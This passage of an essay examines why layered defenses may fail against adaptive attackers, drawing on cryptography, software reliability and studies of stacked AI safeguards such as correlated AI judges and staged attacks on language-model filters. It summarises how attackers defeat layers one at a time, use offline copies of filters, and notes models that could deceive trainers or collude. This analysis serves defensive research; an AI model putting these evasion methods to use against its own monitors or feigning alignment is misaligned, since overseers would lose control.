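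Selection cannot favor partly correct answers in this task. If the switches are set at random, any two different answers predict the same state of the light exactly half the time. An organism that is right about 19 switches and wrong about one therefore scores 0, the same as one that is wrong about all 20. No mutation raises the score until one happens to produce the complete answer. Valiant proved that parity functions are not evolvable under these conditions, whatever form the organism's rules take.

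A learner can solve the problem easily, because each observation of the switch positions and the state of the light rules out about half of the remaining wrong answers. After 30 random observations, the expected number of wrong answers left is about 0.001. Each observation is a simple equation, so the learner can solve the equations together instead of checking a million possibilities. An observation that contradicts the learner's current guess is as useful as one that confirms it.

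Other rules are easy for selection to find. Suppose the light is on only when three particular switches are all on. An organism that always responds "on" is wrong in seven-eighths of situations. If a mutation makes it respond "on" only when one of those switches is on, it is wrong in three-eighths. With two of the switches it is wrong in one-eighth, and with all three it is never wrong. Each correct step raises the score, so selection can find the switches one at a time. Valiant proved that such rules, called monotone conjunctions, are evolvable when the situations are random.

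According to *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions*, Feldman later showed that the evolvable families are exactly those that can be learned using only feedback on how well each proposed rule performs. The limit therefore comes from the feedback that selection uses, and faster or more inventive mutation would not remove it if that feedback were still only average scores.

These theorems show that an adversary able to study its individual failures can solve some problems that selection cannot, even with the same number of attempts. Miss rates measured against blind variation can therefore badly overstate how well a defense will hold against such an adversary. But the theorems don't predict how quickly a hacker or an AI system will break a real defense. They describe how the difficulty grows with n, Valiant's result on parity assumes random situations, and a layered defense is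 not a parity function. Fidalgo and Ye (2025) note in *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* that the theory had received little empirical testing before they simulated it.

### When the attacker sees only the final result

A planner's advantage depends on what it learns from failed attempts. If Simon's safe is silent and its combination was chosen at random, each failure rules out only one of 10²⁰ combinations. A burglar with perfect memory needs 5 × 10¹⁹ tries on average, compared with 10²⁰ for one who forgets every result. Intelligence can't improve on that factor of two, because the failures contain no pattern. When an attacker learns only whether it has beaten all the defenses at once, planning does not by itself reduce the work from the product of the tries each defense requires to their sum.

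This is a strong reason for defenders to hide the verdicts of individual layers, but hiding them protects less when the burglar starts with good guesses. Simon names two main sources of selectivity in problem solving, feedback on the current attempt and previous experience. People often choose birthdays as combinations, and a planner that knows this will try birthdays first. Better guesses raise p in Lohn's first formula. If a planner's chance against each of four layers rises from 5 to 10 percent, the expected number of attempts falls from 160,000 to 10,000. At 50 percent it falls to 16, which is little protection even though the chances still multiply.

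Hiding which layer blocked an attempt also stops helping once the attacker knows how to beat most of the layers. If it can already get past three of the four, the final result shows whether it beat the fourth. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of beating that layer, the attacker needs about 20 attempts. If two layers remain, each with the same odds, it must beat both in the same attempt, which takes about 400 tries. A defender who replaces one compromised layer at a time therefore gets much less protection than one who replaces several together, even if the new layers are equally good.

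The attacker may not need feedback from the real defense. If it can obtain a copy of a layer, or build something similar, it can test as many attempts as it likes in private and submit only those that worked on the copy.

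## Working on the defenses offline

An attacker working on a copy of a defense triggers no alarms or account lockouts, and the number of tries is limited only by how much computing power the attacker can get. The defender may then see only one attempt on the real defense, and that attempt may succeed.

Cryptographers have long assumed that attackers will work on the defenses offline. They have also determined when a second layer multiplies an attacker's work and when it adds almost nothing, with exact results for some systems.

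### Kerckhoffs's principle

In an 1883 essay on military cryptography, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key, a short secret that the sender and recipient share, should have to stay hidden. If the enemy learns the key, people can change it in minutes, but changing the whole system means retraining and re-equipping everyone who uses it. *Blown to Bits* adds that a widely known method that nobody seems to have broken is more reliable than a secret one, because experts have had the chance to find its faults.

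A defense that works only while its design is secret will fail everywhere at once if the design leaks. Suppose four layers each miss one attack in 100 when attackers don't know how they work, but none of them stops an attacker who does. If there is a 10 percent chance that someone steals the documents describing all four, the average joint miss rate is about one in 10. Multiplying the four miss rates would give one in 100 million. If only one of the four layers depends on secrecy, the same chance of a leak gives an average of about one in 9 million.

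Defenders can still keep their designs private, since this slows attackers down, but they shouldn't rely on that secrecy when they calculate how safe they are.

### Meeting in the middle

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, followed Kerckhoffs's principle. The algorithm was public, and its security rested on a 56-bit key, which has 2⁵⁶ (about 7 × 10¹⁶) possible values. Many cryptographers thought that was too few. An obvious remedy was to encrypt each message twice, using two independently chosen keys. There are 2¹¹² (about 5 × 10³³) pairs of keys, far too many to try.

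In *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (1977), Diffie and Hellman described an attack on double encryption that needs only about 2⁵⁷ operations, twice the work of breaking a single key. The attacker starts with one message and its doubly encrypted version. They encrypt the message under every possible first key and store the 2⁵⁶ results in a table. Then they decrypt the doubly encrypted version under every possible second key and look up each result in the table. The right pair of keys produces the same intermediate text from both directions, so cryptographers call this a meet-in-the-middle attack. Pommerening notes in *Bitblock Ciphers* that the same approach had worked against earlier rotor machines.

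DES encrypts 64-bit blocks, so about 2¹¹² ÷ 2⁶⁴ = 2⁴⁸ wrong key pairs also produce the same intermediate text by chance. Checking these pairs against a second message eliminates nearly all of them and adds less than 1 percent to the work.

The attack works because the attacker can calculate the intermediate text from either side using only one of the keys. It succeeds even though the real system never reveals that text, so hiding the results of individual layers offers no protection. Even when the keys are independent, so that knowing one reveals nothing about the other, the work of finding them adds instead of multiplying.

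The attacker does need an enormous table: at eight bytes per entry, the intermediate texts alone would fill about 576 million gigabytes. An attacker with less memory can take more time. They could store results for 2⁴⁰ of the possible first keys, run through all the second keys, and repeat this 2¹⁶ times to cover every first key. That takes about 2⁷² operations, which is still far below 2¹¹².

A third encryption with a third independent key helps much more than the second did. Wherever the attacker splits the three encryptions, one side involves two keys, so the attack takes about 2¹¹² operations. Three layers provide roughly the strength designers had hoped to get from two.

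Some designers proposed encrypting three times with only two keys, reusing the first key for the last step. Merkle and Hellman (1981), in *On the security of multiple encryption*, showed that about 2⁵⁶ operations and 2⁵⁶ words of memory would break this too. But the attack requires the real system to encrypt about 2⁵⁶ messages chosen by the attacker, so a defender could prevent it by limiting requests. Merkle still took the result seriously in his earlier thesis chapter, *On the Security of Multiple Encryption* (1979), because ciphers that fall to chosen messages have often fallen later to attackers with less access. He traced both weaknesses to keys that split into "two halves which did not interact" and recommended using every bit of the key repeatedly throughout the encryption.

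### Joining two hash functions

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short, fixed-length output that serves as its fingerprint. It is secure only if nobody can find a collision, meaning two messages with the same output. When the output has n bits, an attacker who hashes about 2ⁿᐟ² messages will probably find a collision, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of messages. For a 128-bit output, that is about 2⁶⁴ messages.

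Joining the outputs of two 128-bit hash functions gives a 256-bit fingerprint. Many cryptographers believed that finding a collision would then take about 2¹²⁸ tries if the functions were independent. Joux (2004) showed in *Multicollisions in Iterated Hash Functions* that about 2⁷⁰ tries are enough if one of the functions is iterated, meaning that it reads a message one block at a time and carries forward only a short internal state, here 128 bits.

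The attacker first finds two different blocks that take F from its starting state to the same next state, which takes about 2⁶⁴ tries. From that state, the attacker finds another such pair in about as many tries. Choosing one block from each pair gives four messages with the same output under F. After 64 pairs, there are 2⁶⁴ such messages, found in about 64 × 2⁶⁴ = 2⁷⁰ tries. The attacker then hashes these messages with G, and 2⁶⁴ messages are enough that two will probably collide under G as well as F.

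The attack exploits the fact that F carries only its internal state from one block to the next. Each new pair adds the same amount of work but doubles the number of colliding messages. The attack works even if G is a random oracle, an idealized function that gives every message its own random output. A random oracle has no connection to F, so even complete independence between the functions does not make the difficulties multiply. For q iterated functions of n bits each, Joux estimates the work of finding a collision at around nᑫ⁻¹ × 2ⁿᐟ². With three 128-bit functions this is about 2⁷⁸, compared with the 2¹⁹² that a 384-bit fingerprint should provide.

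Joux looked for published systems that the attack would break and found none. The designers of the RIPEMD family of hash functions had sketched a longer version that runs two calculations side by side and swaps part of their internal states after every round, so an attacker can't build collisions in one calculation while ignoring the other. In *Design Principles for Iterated Hash Functions*, Lucks (2004) proposed a larger internal state, so that finding each pair of blocks takes more computation. Hoch and Shamir showed in *Breaking the ICE* that having each function read the message several times is not enough.

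Designers of layered defenses often keep the layers separate so that one fault won't disable them all. In double encryption and joined hash functions, this separation let the attacker work on each layer individually.

### When the difficulties do multiply

Cryptographers have also proved direct product theorems, which show that in some systems an attacker's chance of beating every layer is roughly the product of the chances of beating each one, whatever strategy the attacker uses. *Hardness amplification of weakly verifiable puzzles* (Canetti, Halevi and Steiner, 2005) proves one for puzzles whose maker can check an answer quickly, even if the solver can't. An example is a CAPTCHA, the distorted text that a website asks visitors to read. The program that draws the image has the word stored, but a program trying to read the image may have no way to check its answer.

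Formally, one procedure generates a random puzzle p together with secret checking information c, and another uses p and c to decide whether an answer is correct. The solver sees only p. A puzzle is (1 − ε)-hard if no efficient solver can succeed with a probability noticeably greater than ε. The theorem is:

if one puzzle is (1 − ε)-hard, then n independent puzzles together are (1 − εⁿ)-hard

If no efficient attacker can solve one puzzle more than 5 percent of the time, none can solve four at once more than about one time in 160,000. The product rule gives the same figure, but this limit applies to every efficient attacker, including one that studies all four puzzles together.

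The proof shows that anyone who could beat this limit could also solve a single puzzle too often. Suppose no efficient program can solve one puzzle more than 10 percent of the time, but someone claims to have a program that solves two at once 4 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. There are two possibilities:

- Some particular puzzle, when it comes first, leads the program to solve the other at least 20 percent of the time. Anyone could then always put that puzzle first and solve single puzzles 20 percent of the time.
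- No such puzzle exists, so the program solves the second puzzle less than 20 percent of the time whatever comes first. Since it solves both 4 percent of the time, its first answer must be right in more than a fifth of the runs where its second is right. Someone with a single puzzle to solve can put it first, make up second puzzles, and rerun the program until it gets a second one right. They can tell when this happens because they made those puzzles themselves. They then submit the program's first answer, which is right more than 20 percent of the time.

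Both contradict the 10 percent limit.

The theorem has conditions that many real defenses don't meet. The puzzles must be new and independent, and their maker must be able to generate and check them efficiently. A one-time login code comes close to meeting these conditions, because an old code is useless. A content filter that stays the same between requests is more like a reused puzzle, so an attacker who solves it once can keep using the answer.

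Someone must also show that no efficient attacker can beat a single puzzle more than a fraction ε of the time. Testing a filter against a collection of known attacks doesn't show this. "Efficient" here covers any running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the puzzle's size. If ε is 5 percent, turning a program that solves four puzzles into one that solves a single puzzle could multiply its running time by more than 20⁷, or about a billion. To get a firm guarantee for the four, a defender would need to know that each puzzle resists attackers with that much more computing power.

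The theorem multiplies probabilities of success, not amounts of work. Suppose an attacker has to find two separate DES keys and has time to try 1 percent of the possibilities for each. The chance of finding both is one in 10,000. An attacker who has time to try every key will find both with certainty, in only twice the time it takes to find one. Adding a layer therefore greatly reduces the chance of success for attackers who usually fail at a single layer, but working offline gives an attacker time to get through each one.

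Requiring a correct answer to every puzzle also shuts out some honest users. If people solve a CAPTCHA 90 percent of the time and a program solves it 10 percent of the time, requiring five correct answers out of five admits the program once in 100,000 tries but turns away 41 percent of people. Requiring only three correct answers admits 99 percent of people and still admits the program less than 1 percent of the time. *Chernoff-type Direct Product Theorems* extends the mathematical guarantee to such thresholds.

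The chances of solving each puzzle may not multiply at all when the maker can't check the answers efficiently. Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor, in *Does parallel repetition reduce the error in computationally sound protocols?* (1997), constructed four-message exchanges in which a cheater is as likely to succeed in many copies at once as in one. Canetti and colleagues turned this example into a puzzle, which can be pictured with sealed envelopes. The solver receives an envelope containing a 0 or a 1 and must return a different sealed envelope containing the same digit. Since the solver can't see inside the first envelope, the chance of success is one half.

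A solver can solve two such puzzles together half the time, rather than the expected one time in four, by answering each puzzle with the envelope from the other. Both answers are then right whenever the two digits match. With more puzzles, the rule requires the digits to add up to an even number, and the same trick still solves all of them half the time. The digital version relies on a kind of envelope that cryptographers only know how to build with extra assumptions, such as a random string that everyone shares.

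Pietrzak and Wikström's *Parallel Repetition of Computationally Sound Protocols Revisited* (2012) gives an even stronger counterexample, a single eight-message exchange for which no practical number of copies lowers the cheater's chance of success below a fixed level. However, Pass and Venkitasubramaniam proved that repetition works when the exchange has a fixed number of rounds and the checker's messages consist only of random coin flips. Haitner's *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument* showed that a small change to any such exchange makes repetition effective again, though it makes a single copy slightly less secure.

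### How much of a real defense an attacker can copy

An attacker can copy DES exactly, so a key that works on the copy also works on the real system. Copies of other defenses are usually less accurate.

McKenzie and colleagues distinguish between white-box access to a language model's safeguards, in which the attacker has a filter's complete internal parameters, and black-box access, in which the attacker learns only whether the filter blocked a request. An attacker with the parameters can also see the filter's score. Lowering that score from 0.9 to 0.8 is progress even if the filter would still block the request, but an attacker who sees only the refusal can't detect it. Attackers without the parameters can use a publicly available filter as a substitute or train their own. An attack that McKenzie and colleagues prepared entirely on substitutes had a 33 percent success rate.

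Attackers can buy or download many of the products that protect computer networks and privately test their own software against these products. Copying how a particular organization has configured them, how its machines are connected, and which alerts its staff read is harder. Human procedures are even harder to copy. An attacker may obtain a rulebook that requires two people to approve a payment, and can rehearse a deception on other people or on a language model, but it is unclear how well the rehearsal predicts a particular employee's reaction on a given day.

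Even small errors in a copy matter, because attacks that work are rare. Suppose a real filter misses one attack in 1,000, and the attacker's copy matches the filter's output 99 percent of the time. Out of 100,000 candidate attacks, 100 would get past the real filter, and the copy passes 99 of them. It also wrongly passes 1 percent of the other 99,900, or 999. Only 99 of the 1,098 attacks that get past the copy, or 9 percent, would get past the real filter.

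That is still 90 times better than choosing attacks at random. With four such layers and four such copies, a prepared attack would get through about once in 15,000 tries if the copies' errors were independent, compared with once in 10¹² for a random attack. If the copies tended to err on the same attacks, the attacker would need fewer tries, perhaps as few as 11. An attacker can also improve the odds by keeping only the attacks that beat the copies by a wide margin.

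The attacker's copy doesn't include a layer that the attacker doesn't know about. If that layer lets through one prepared attack in 100, independently of the other layers, the attacker needs 1.5 million tries instead of 15,000. A secret layer can therefore be worth having, at least until the attacker notices that too many prepared attacks are failing and looks for the reason.

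## Aiming at weaknesses the defenses share

A defense can perform exactly as the product rule predicts on ordinary attacks and still fail against someone who chooses which attack to send.

Suppose there are a million kinds of attack, and each of three layers misses a random 1 percent of them. The first layer misses 10,000 kinds, the second misses about 100 of those, and the third misses about one of those 100. An attacker who picks kinds at random gets through about once in a million tries, but one who has found the kind that all three layers miss gets through every time.

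On average, one kind of attack passes all three layers, but some defenses of this sort have no gap. Each of the million kinds has a one-in-a-million chance of passing all three, so the chance that none does is 0.999999 to the millionth power, or about 37 percent. In that case the defense stops even an attacker who knows everything about it. In the other 63 percent of cases, at least one kind of attack works reliably.

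More layers still help, because they make it less likely that a gap exists. If there are K kinds of attack and each of n independent layers misses a share m of them, then

expected kinds that pass every layer = K × mⁿ

This is the same formula as for drug resistance, with kinds of attack in place of cells. A fourth layer would lower the expected number of gaps from 1 to 0.01, leaving about a 1 percent chance that any remain. But nobody knows K for attacks on software or language models, and attackers can raise it by inventing new kinds. With a billion kinds, the same four layers would leave about ten gaps.

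The attacker also has to find the gap. If there is only one, finding it by trial and error takes about 500,000 attempts on average. A defender might notice that many attempts unless the attacker makes them on private copies of the layers.

### Chance and choice

Littlewood and Strigini argue that defenders should reason about deliberate attacks in terms of probability, because they don't know who will attack, when or how. But their paper *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004) also points out that the rate of intrusions changes once someone discovers a hole. Intruders may then use it intensively until the defender fixes it, so the earlier rate no longer predicts later intrusions.

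Defenders should also divide their effort differently when the attacker can choose where to strike. Golany and colleagues (2009) made this distinction between probabilistic risks, such as natural disasters, and strategic risks, such as terrorism. A terrorist, unlike an earthquake, may avoid reinforced buildings.

Suppose 90 percent of the attacks on a filter are of a common type and 10 percent are of a rare type, and the filter misses 8 percent of each. The defender has four days to improve it, and each day of work on a type halves that type's miss rate. If the mix of attacks stays the same, the defender should spend all four days on the common type. The miss rate for that type then falls to 0.5 percent, and the overall miss rate falls to 1.25 percent.

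That plan leaves the miss rate for the rare type at 8 percent, so attackers who can choose will use only that type, and the four days of work will not have helped against them. Spending two days on each type lowers both miss rates to 2 percent. This is worse on the original mix of attacks (2 percent missed instead of 1.25) but better against attackers who can choose (2 percent instead of 8). A defender who judges the filter by its average miss rate on past attacks would choose the first plan, which is the wrong one against such attackers.

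### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

In the example of a million kinds of attack, the layers' weaknesses overlapped only by chance. The weaknesses of real defenses tend to overlap more than that, even when the builders never communicate. Software engineers studied this problem in the 1980s because of N-version programming. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The result should be highly reliable if the versions fail independently.

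Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that such versions will usually fail together more often than independence predicts, simply because some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on input x. If two programmers are picked at random and work separately, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that occur in use gives

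chance that both fail = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The product rule gives only the square of the mean and leaves out the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. Variance can't be negative, so the true chance is never lower than the product rule's answer. The two are equal only if every input that can occur is equally difficult.

Suppose one input in ten is hard and causes 10 percent of programs to fail, while the other inputs cause no failures. Each program then fails on 1 percent of inputs on average. Under the product rule, two programs would fail together on one input in 10,000, but the true figure is one in 1,000 because both face the same hard inputs. For three programs, the product rule gives one in a million, and the true figure is one in 10,000. Even if the programmers did not influence each other, a failure by one program means the input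 was hard, so another program is more likely to fail on it too.

In this model, the environment determines how often each input occurs, but an attacker can change those frequencies. By sending only hard inputs, the attacker makes two programs fail together 1 percent of the time, which is 100 times the rate given by the product rule. Once the teams have finished two particular programs, an attacker who finds one input that defeats both can use it repeatedly.

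Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 programs by students at two universities. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, but all used the same specification, and every program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random test cases and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

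Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9 percent of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such tests if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

A shared teacher can't fully explain the overlap. One program from the University of Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from the University of California at Irvine failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times. Some of the mistakes were conceptual. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true with limited numerical precision. At least two programmers overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight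 line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application and didn't claim that N-version programming never works. Some of its proponents disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

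Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the entry tests. In a million random cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

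Combining programs still helped. A single program failed an average of 387 times, while a majority vote among three failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no failures. A layered defense would do better on the same cases, because it fails only when every layer misses, while a vote fails when two of the three programs are wrong. But these cases were random, and an attacker facing a group that did fail would need only one of the failing inputs.

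Even a perfect record on random tests can't prove that joint failures are extremely rare. If two layers never fail together in a million tests, their true joint failure rate could still be as high as three in a million, since a million tests at that rate would produce no joint failures about one time in twenty. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

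### Layers with opposite weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's model draws every program from the same population, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), extended it to versions built by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty. If θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the chances that A and B fail on input x, then

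chance that both fail = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both A and B, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If it is negative, A and B fail together less often than independent layers would.

Suppose an attack can be of type 1 or type 2, which are equally common. Layer A misses 1.9 percent of type 1 and 0.1 percent of type 2, for an average of 1 percent. Layer B also misses 1 percent on average, but its weaknesses could follow any of three patterns. If the layers fail independently within each type, their joint miss rates are:

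| Layer B's weakness | Attacks of random type | Attacker always uses the better type |
|---|---|---|
| Same as A's | 1 in 5,500 | 1 in 2,800 |
| Equal for both types | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,300 |
| Opposite to A's | 1 in 53,000 | 1 in 53,000 |

Testing layer B alone would give 1 percent in every row. The pair is about ten times better with opposite weaknesses than with the same weaknesses against random attacks, and 19 times better against an attacker who can choose the attack type. The attacker gains nothing by choosing in that case, because both types are equally hard to get past the pair. In the middle row, A and B are independent on average, but choosing the type nearly doubles the attacker's chances.

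Littlewood and Strigini apply the same equation to intrusion detectors, which watch a network for signs of an attack. They show that the two detectors with the best individual scores may not be the best pair, and recommend measuring each detector against each type of attack. Conditions such as heavy network traffic should count as part of the type, because they can weaken both detectors at once. A single average miss rate isn't enough, because attackers control the mix of attacks.

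Littlewood and Strigini also distinguish several ways to make layers different. Designers can keep the teams apart, which at best produces independence, or require them to use different methods. They can also choose each layer to be strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others. This last approach, which Littlewood and Strigini call tailored diversity, comes closest to the last row of the table. It also requires the most knowledge, because the designer has to know where each layer is weak.

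How much protection several layers provide also depends on the attack. Littlewood and Strigini's example is the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find websites and are meant to keep the service running if any one of them survives. An attacker who has to guess a different password for each server does about 13 times the work. If all 13 run software with the same hidden flaw, an attacker who has broken into one can break into the rest with little extra effort. Placing the servers far apart protects them against fires and floods, but not against a flaw in the software.

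The calculation in the table holds only if the attacker can't do better within a type. A real attacker may discover that a small group of type 1 attacks gets past both layers. Defenders can divide the types more finely and search for such groups, but they can't test every attack someone might invent.

### Written rules and AI judges

Developers increasingly use AI models to check the work of other AI models. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, warns that models from different organizations can share blind spots because they may have learned from the same public code or descend from the same earlier model. Ghanem proposes measuring this with a ratio. If a checking model misses 20 percent of the flaws that a coding model produces but only 10 percent of flaws planted independently, the ratio is 2, which indicates that the two models fail together. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence,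 and a ratio below 1 would mean the models do better than independent ones. Ghanem acknowledges it is still a hypothesis that AI systems which write, defend and test software all fail together.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap for safeguards that review an AI agent's proposed actions before they run. AI agents are models that can take actions such as deleting files or changing a database. Yang tested five safeguards on 1,119 labeled actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. One is a rule layer of 174 text patterns that doesn't use an AI model. The other four are judges, which are language models that read the action and decide whether to allow it.

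Yang's main comparison involves two pairs of layers:

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Product rule's prediction | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

When one AI judge missed a dangerous action, the other also missed it about half the time. The rules missed only about one in eight of the actions missed by the defense paired with them, which is close to their overall miss rate.

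To compare combinations, Yang calculates how many independent layers would give the same joint miss rate:

equivalent number of layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(typical miss rate of one layer)

The typical rate is the geometric mean of the layers' individual rates. For the two AI judges, ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so the second judge adds about a third of an independent layer. These figures count an action as caught if a judge refers it to a human reviewer. When Yang counted referrals as misses, all four judges together were worth about 1.65 layers, while the rules plus a single judge were worth between 1.86 and 2.09.

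Using judges from different companies made little difference. A judge from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek, tested on a smaller set of 431 dangerous actions, were together equivalent to about 1.26 independent layers. Case difficulty may explain part of the overlap, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, but Yang couldn't determine how much. Estimates ranged from 32 to 62 percent of the excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses.

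Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the combination. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services that cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but the new rules caught none of the actions that had got past any group of three judges, so the combined defense was no safer.

Yang states that the data did not establish the rule layer's apparent independence, and seven joint misses are too few to give a precise rate. In one part of the collection, the rules and each judge had no joint misses among 129 dangerous actions, but a true joint-miss rate of 2.3 percent would still give that result about one time in twenty. In another part, which covered cloud services and other areas the rules weren't written for, the rules missed 53 percent of dangerous actions. On a separate collection from another research team, every layer missed most of the cases, and the overlap between the rules' misses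 and the judges' was about midway between independence and the maximum possible.

Nobody in Yang's study was trying to beat the safeguards. An attacker who knows the rules can rewrite an action so that it matches none of them. If the rewriting made the action no easier or harder for the judge to catch, the joint miss rate would rise from 1.3 percent to the judge's own 10.5 percent. The attacker could then look for wording that misleads the judge as well. Yang notes that an earlier study of defenses against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, used an adaptive attacker and found positive correlations between layers.

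Yang's results therefore support combining different kinds of safeguards, but they don't give a miss rate that a defender can rely on under attack. Measuring that rate requires attacking the complete defense.

### Alignment techniques with the same failure modes

Alignment techniques, which aim to make an AI system behave as people intend, can also share weaknesses. Developers often propose layering several in case one fails.

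Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven techniques across seven failure modes, which they define as conditions with a non-negligible chance of making a technique fail. Several of the techniques use feedback to train a model:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that people prefer.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another AI system's ratings, based on written principles.
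- Weak-to-strong generalization trains a capable model on feedback from a less capable supervisor.
- Debate has two AI systems argue before a human judge and rewards the winner.

The other three work differently. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems and uses the combined result to train a stronger one.

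The failure modes also vary. Developers may be unwilling to accept a technique's drawbacks, such as reduced performance. AI capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly, models may start deceiving their trainers early in development, or several systems may collude. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may cause bad behavior in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Judging work may be about as hard as producing it. A model may also behave well in training but generalize dangerously to new situations.

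Dung and Mai's table gives these answers to whether each condition could defeat each technique:

| Technique | Cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Bad generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
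| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization are the easiest to combine with current training methods, but they share five failure modes, so using them together may add little protection when one of those failures occurs. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, bad generalization, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. It is still unclear whether debate works in practice.

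Early deception is especially relevant to planning adversaries, because the AI system in training would itself be the adversary. A model that understood how its trainers rewarded it could pretend to be aligned. The table lists this as a weakness of four of the seven techniques, so the same behavior could defeat several of them.

Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often favor a technique that fails under different conditions from existing ones, even if it is less reliable alone. Suppose an existing technique fails 10 percent of the time. If a second technique also fails 10 percent of the time, including in half of the cases where the first one does, both fail together 5 percent of the time. If the second technique instead fails 30 percent of the time but independently of the first, both fail together 3 percent of the time.

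The table can't provide numbers like these, because its entries are two researchers' judgments about whether a failure is possible. A "yes" could mean a 1 percent chance or a 90 percent chance. Two techniques with a "yes" in the same column might fail in different cases. For example, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization are both vulnerable to collusion, but the systems involved might collude under one and not the other. Techniques with no "yes" in common could still fail together for a reason outside the seven columns.

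Some entries in Dung and Mai's table also don't match their text. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as safe from both. They also call capability growth a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table marks this as unclear. Dung and Mai describe the analysis as exploratory and expect to revise it as they get more evidence. For now, it is most useful for choosing which combinations to test, beginning with those whose techniques appear to fail under different conditions.

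## Experiments on stacked AI safeguards

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, combined three detectors meant to protect image classifiers from manipulated pictures. They fooled all three together with only slightly more distortion than they needed to fool the strongest one alone. Researchers have since run similar experiments on the safeguards around language models.

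### Filters before and after a model

Companies often protect a language model with an input filter, training to refuse harmful requests, and an output filter. McKenzie and colleagues at FAR.AI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford built a stack of this kind from freely available models and attacked it. They protected Qwen3-14B and used a smaller model, Gemma 2, for both filters, giving it written instructions and a few examples of what to block. A more varied pair of filters might have done better.

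The filters were strict enough to reject 15 percent of a set of harmless requests, which is more than most companies could accept, so the test favored the defender.

The main test used ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests for help with weapons. An attack counted as successful on a request if any of its attempts produced an answer that a grading model rated as fully specific and convincing. McKenzie and colleagues first tried three existing attacks that don't adapt to the defense. One, which rephrases each request up to 40 times using persuasion techniques, succeeded on 99 percent of requests against Qwen3-14B alone. With the filters in place, all three attacks scored 0 percent. Much depended on the choice of filter, since the persuasion attack still succeeded on 13 to 84 percent of requests when the researchers replaced Gemma 2 with each of four models built specifically for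 filtering.

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, then tried their staged attack, which beats one layer at a time, as Lohn's learning attacker does. It succeeded on 71 percent of the requests on which every conventional attack had failed. The attacker couldn't see the filters' scores but had semi-separable access, meaning it could tell which layer had blocked each request. The researchers describe this information as critical to the result. The computing time cost about $1,000, not counting the experiments used to tune the method.

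The layers still gave some protection. The text that got requests past the filters also distracted Qwen3-14B and made its answers less useful, which helps explain why the attack's success rate fell from 99 to 71 percent. The 71 percent is the best result from four complete versions of the attack.

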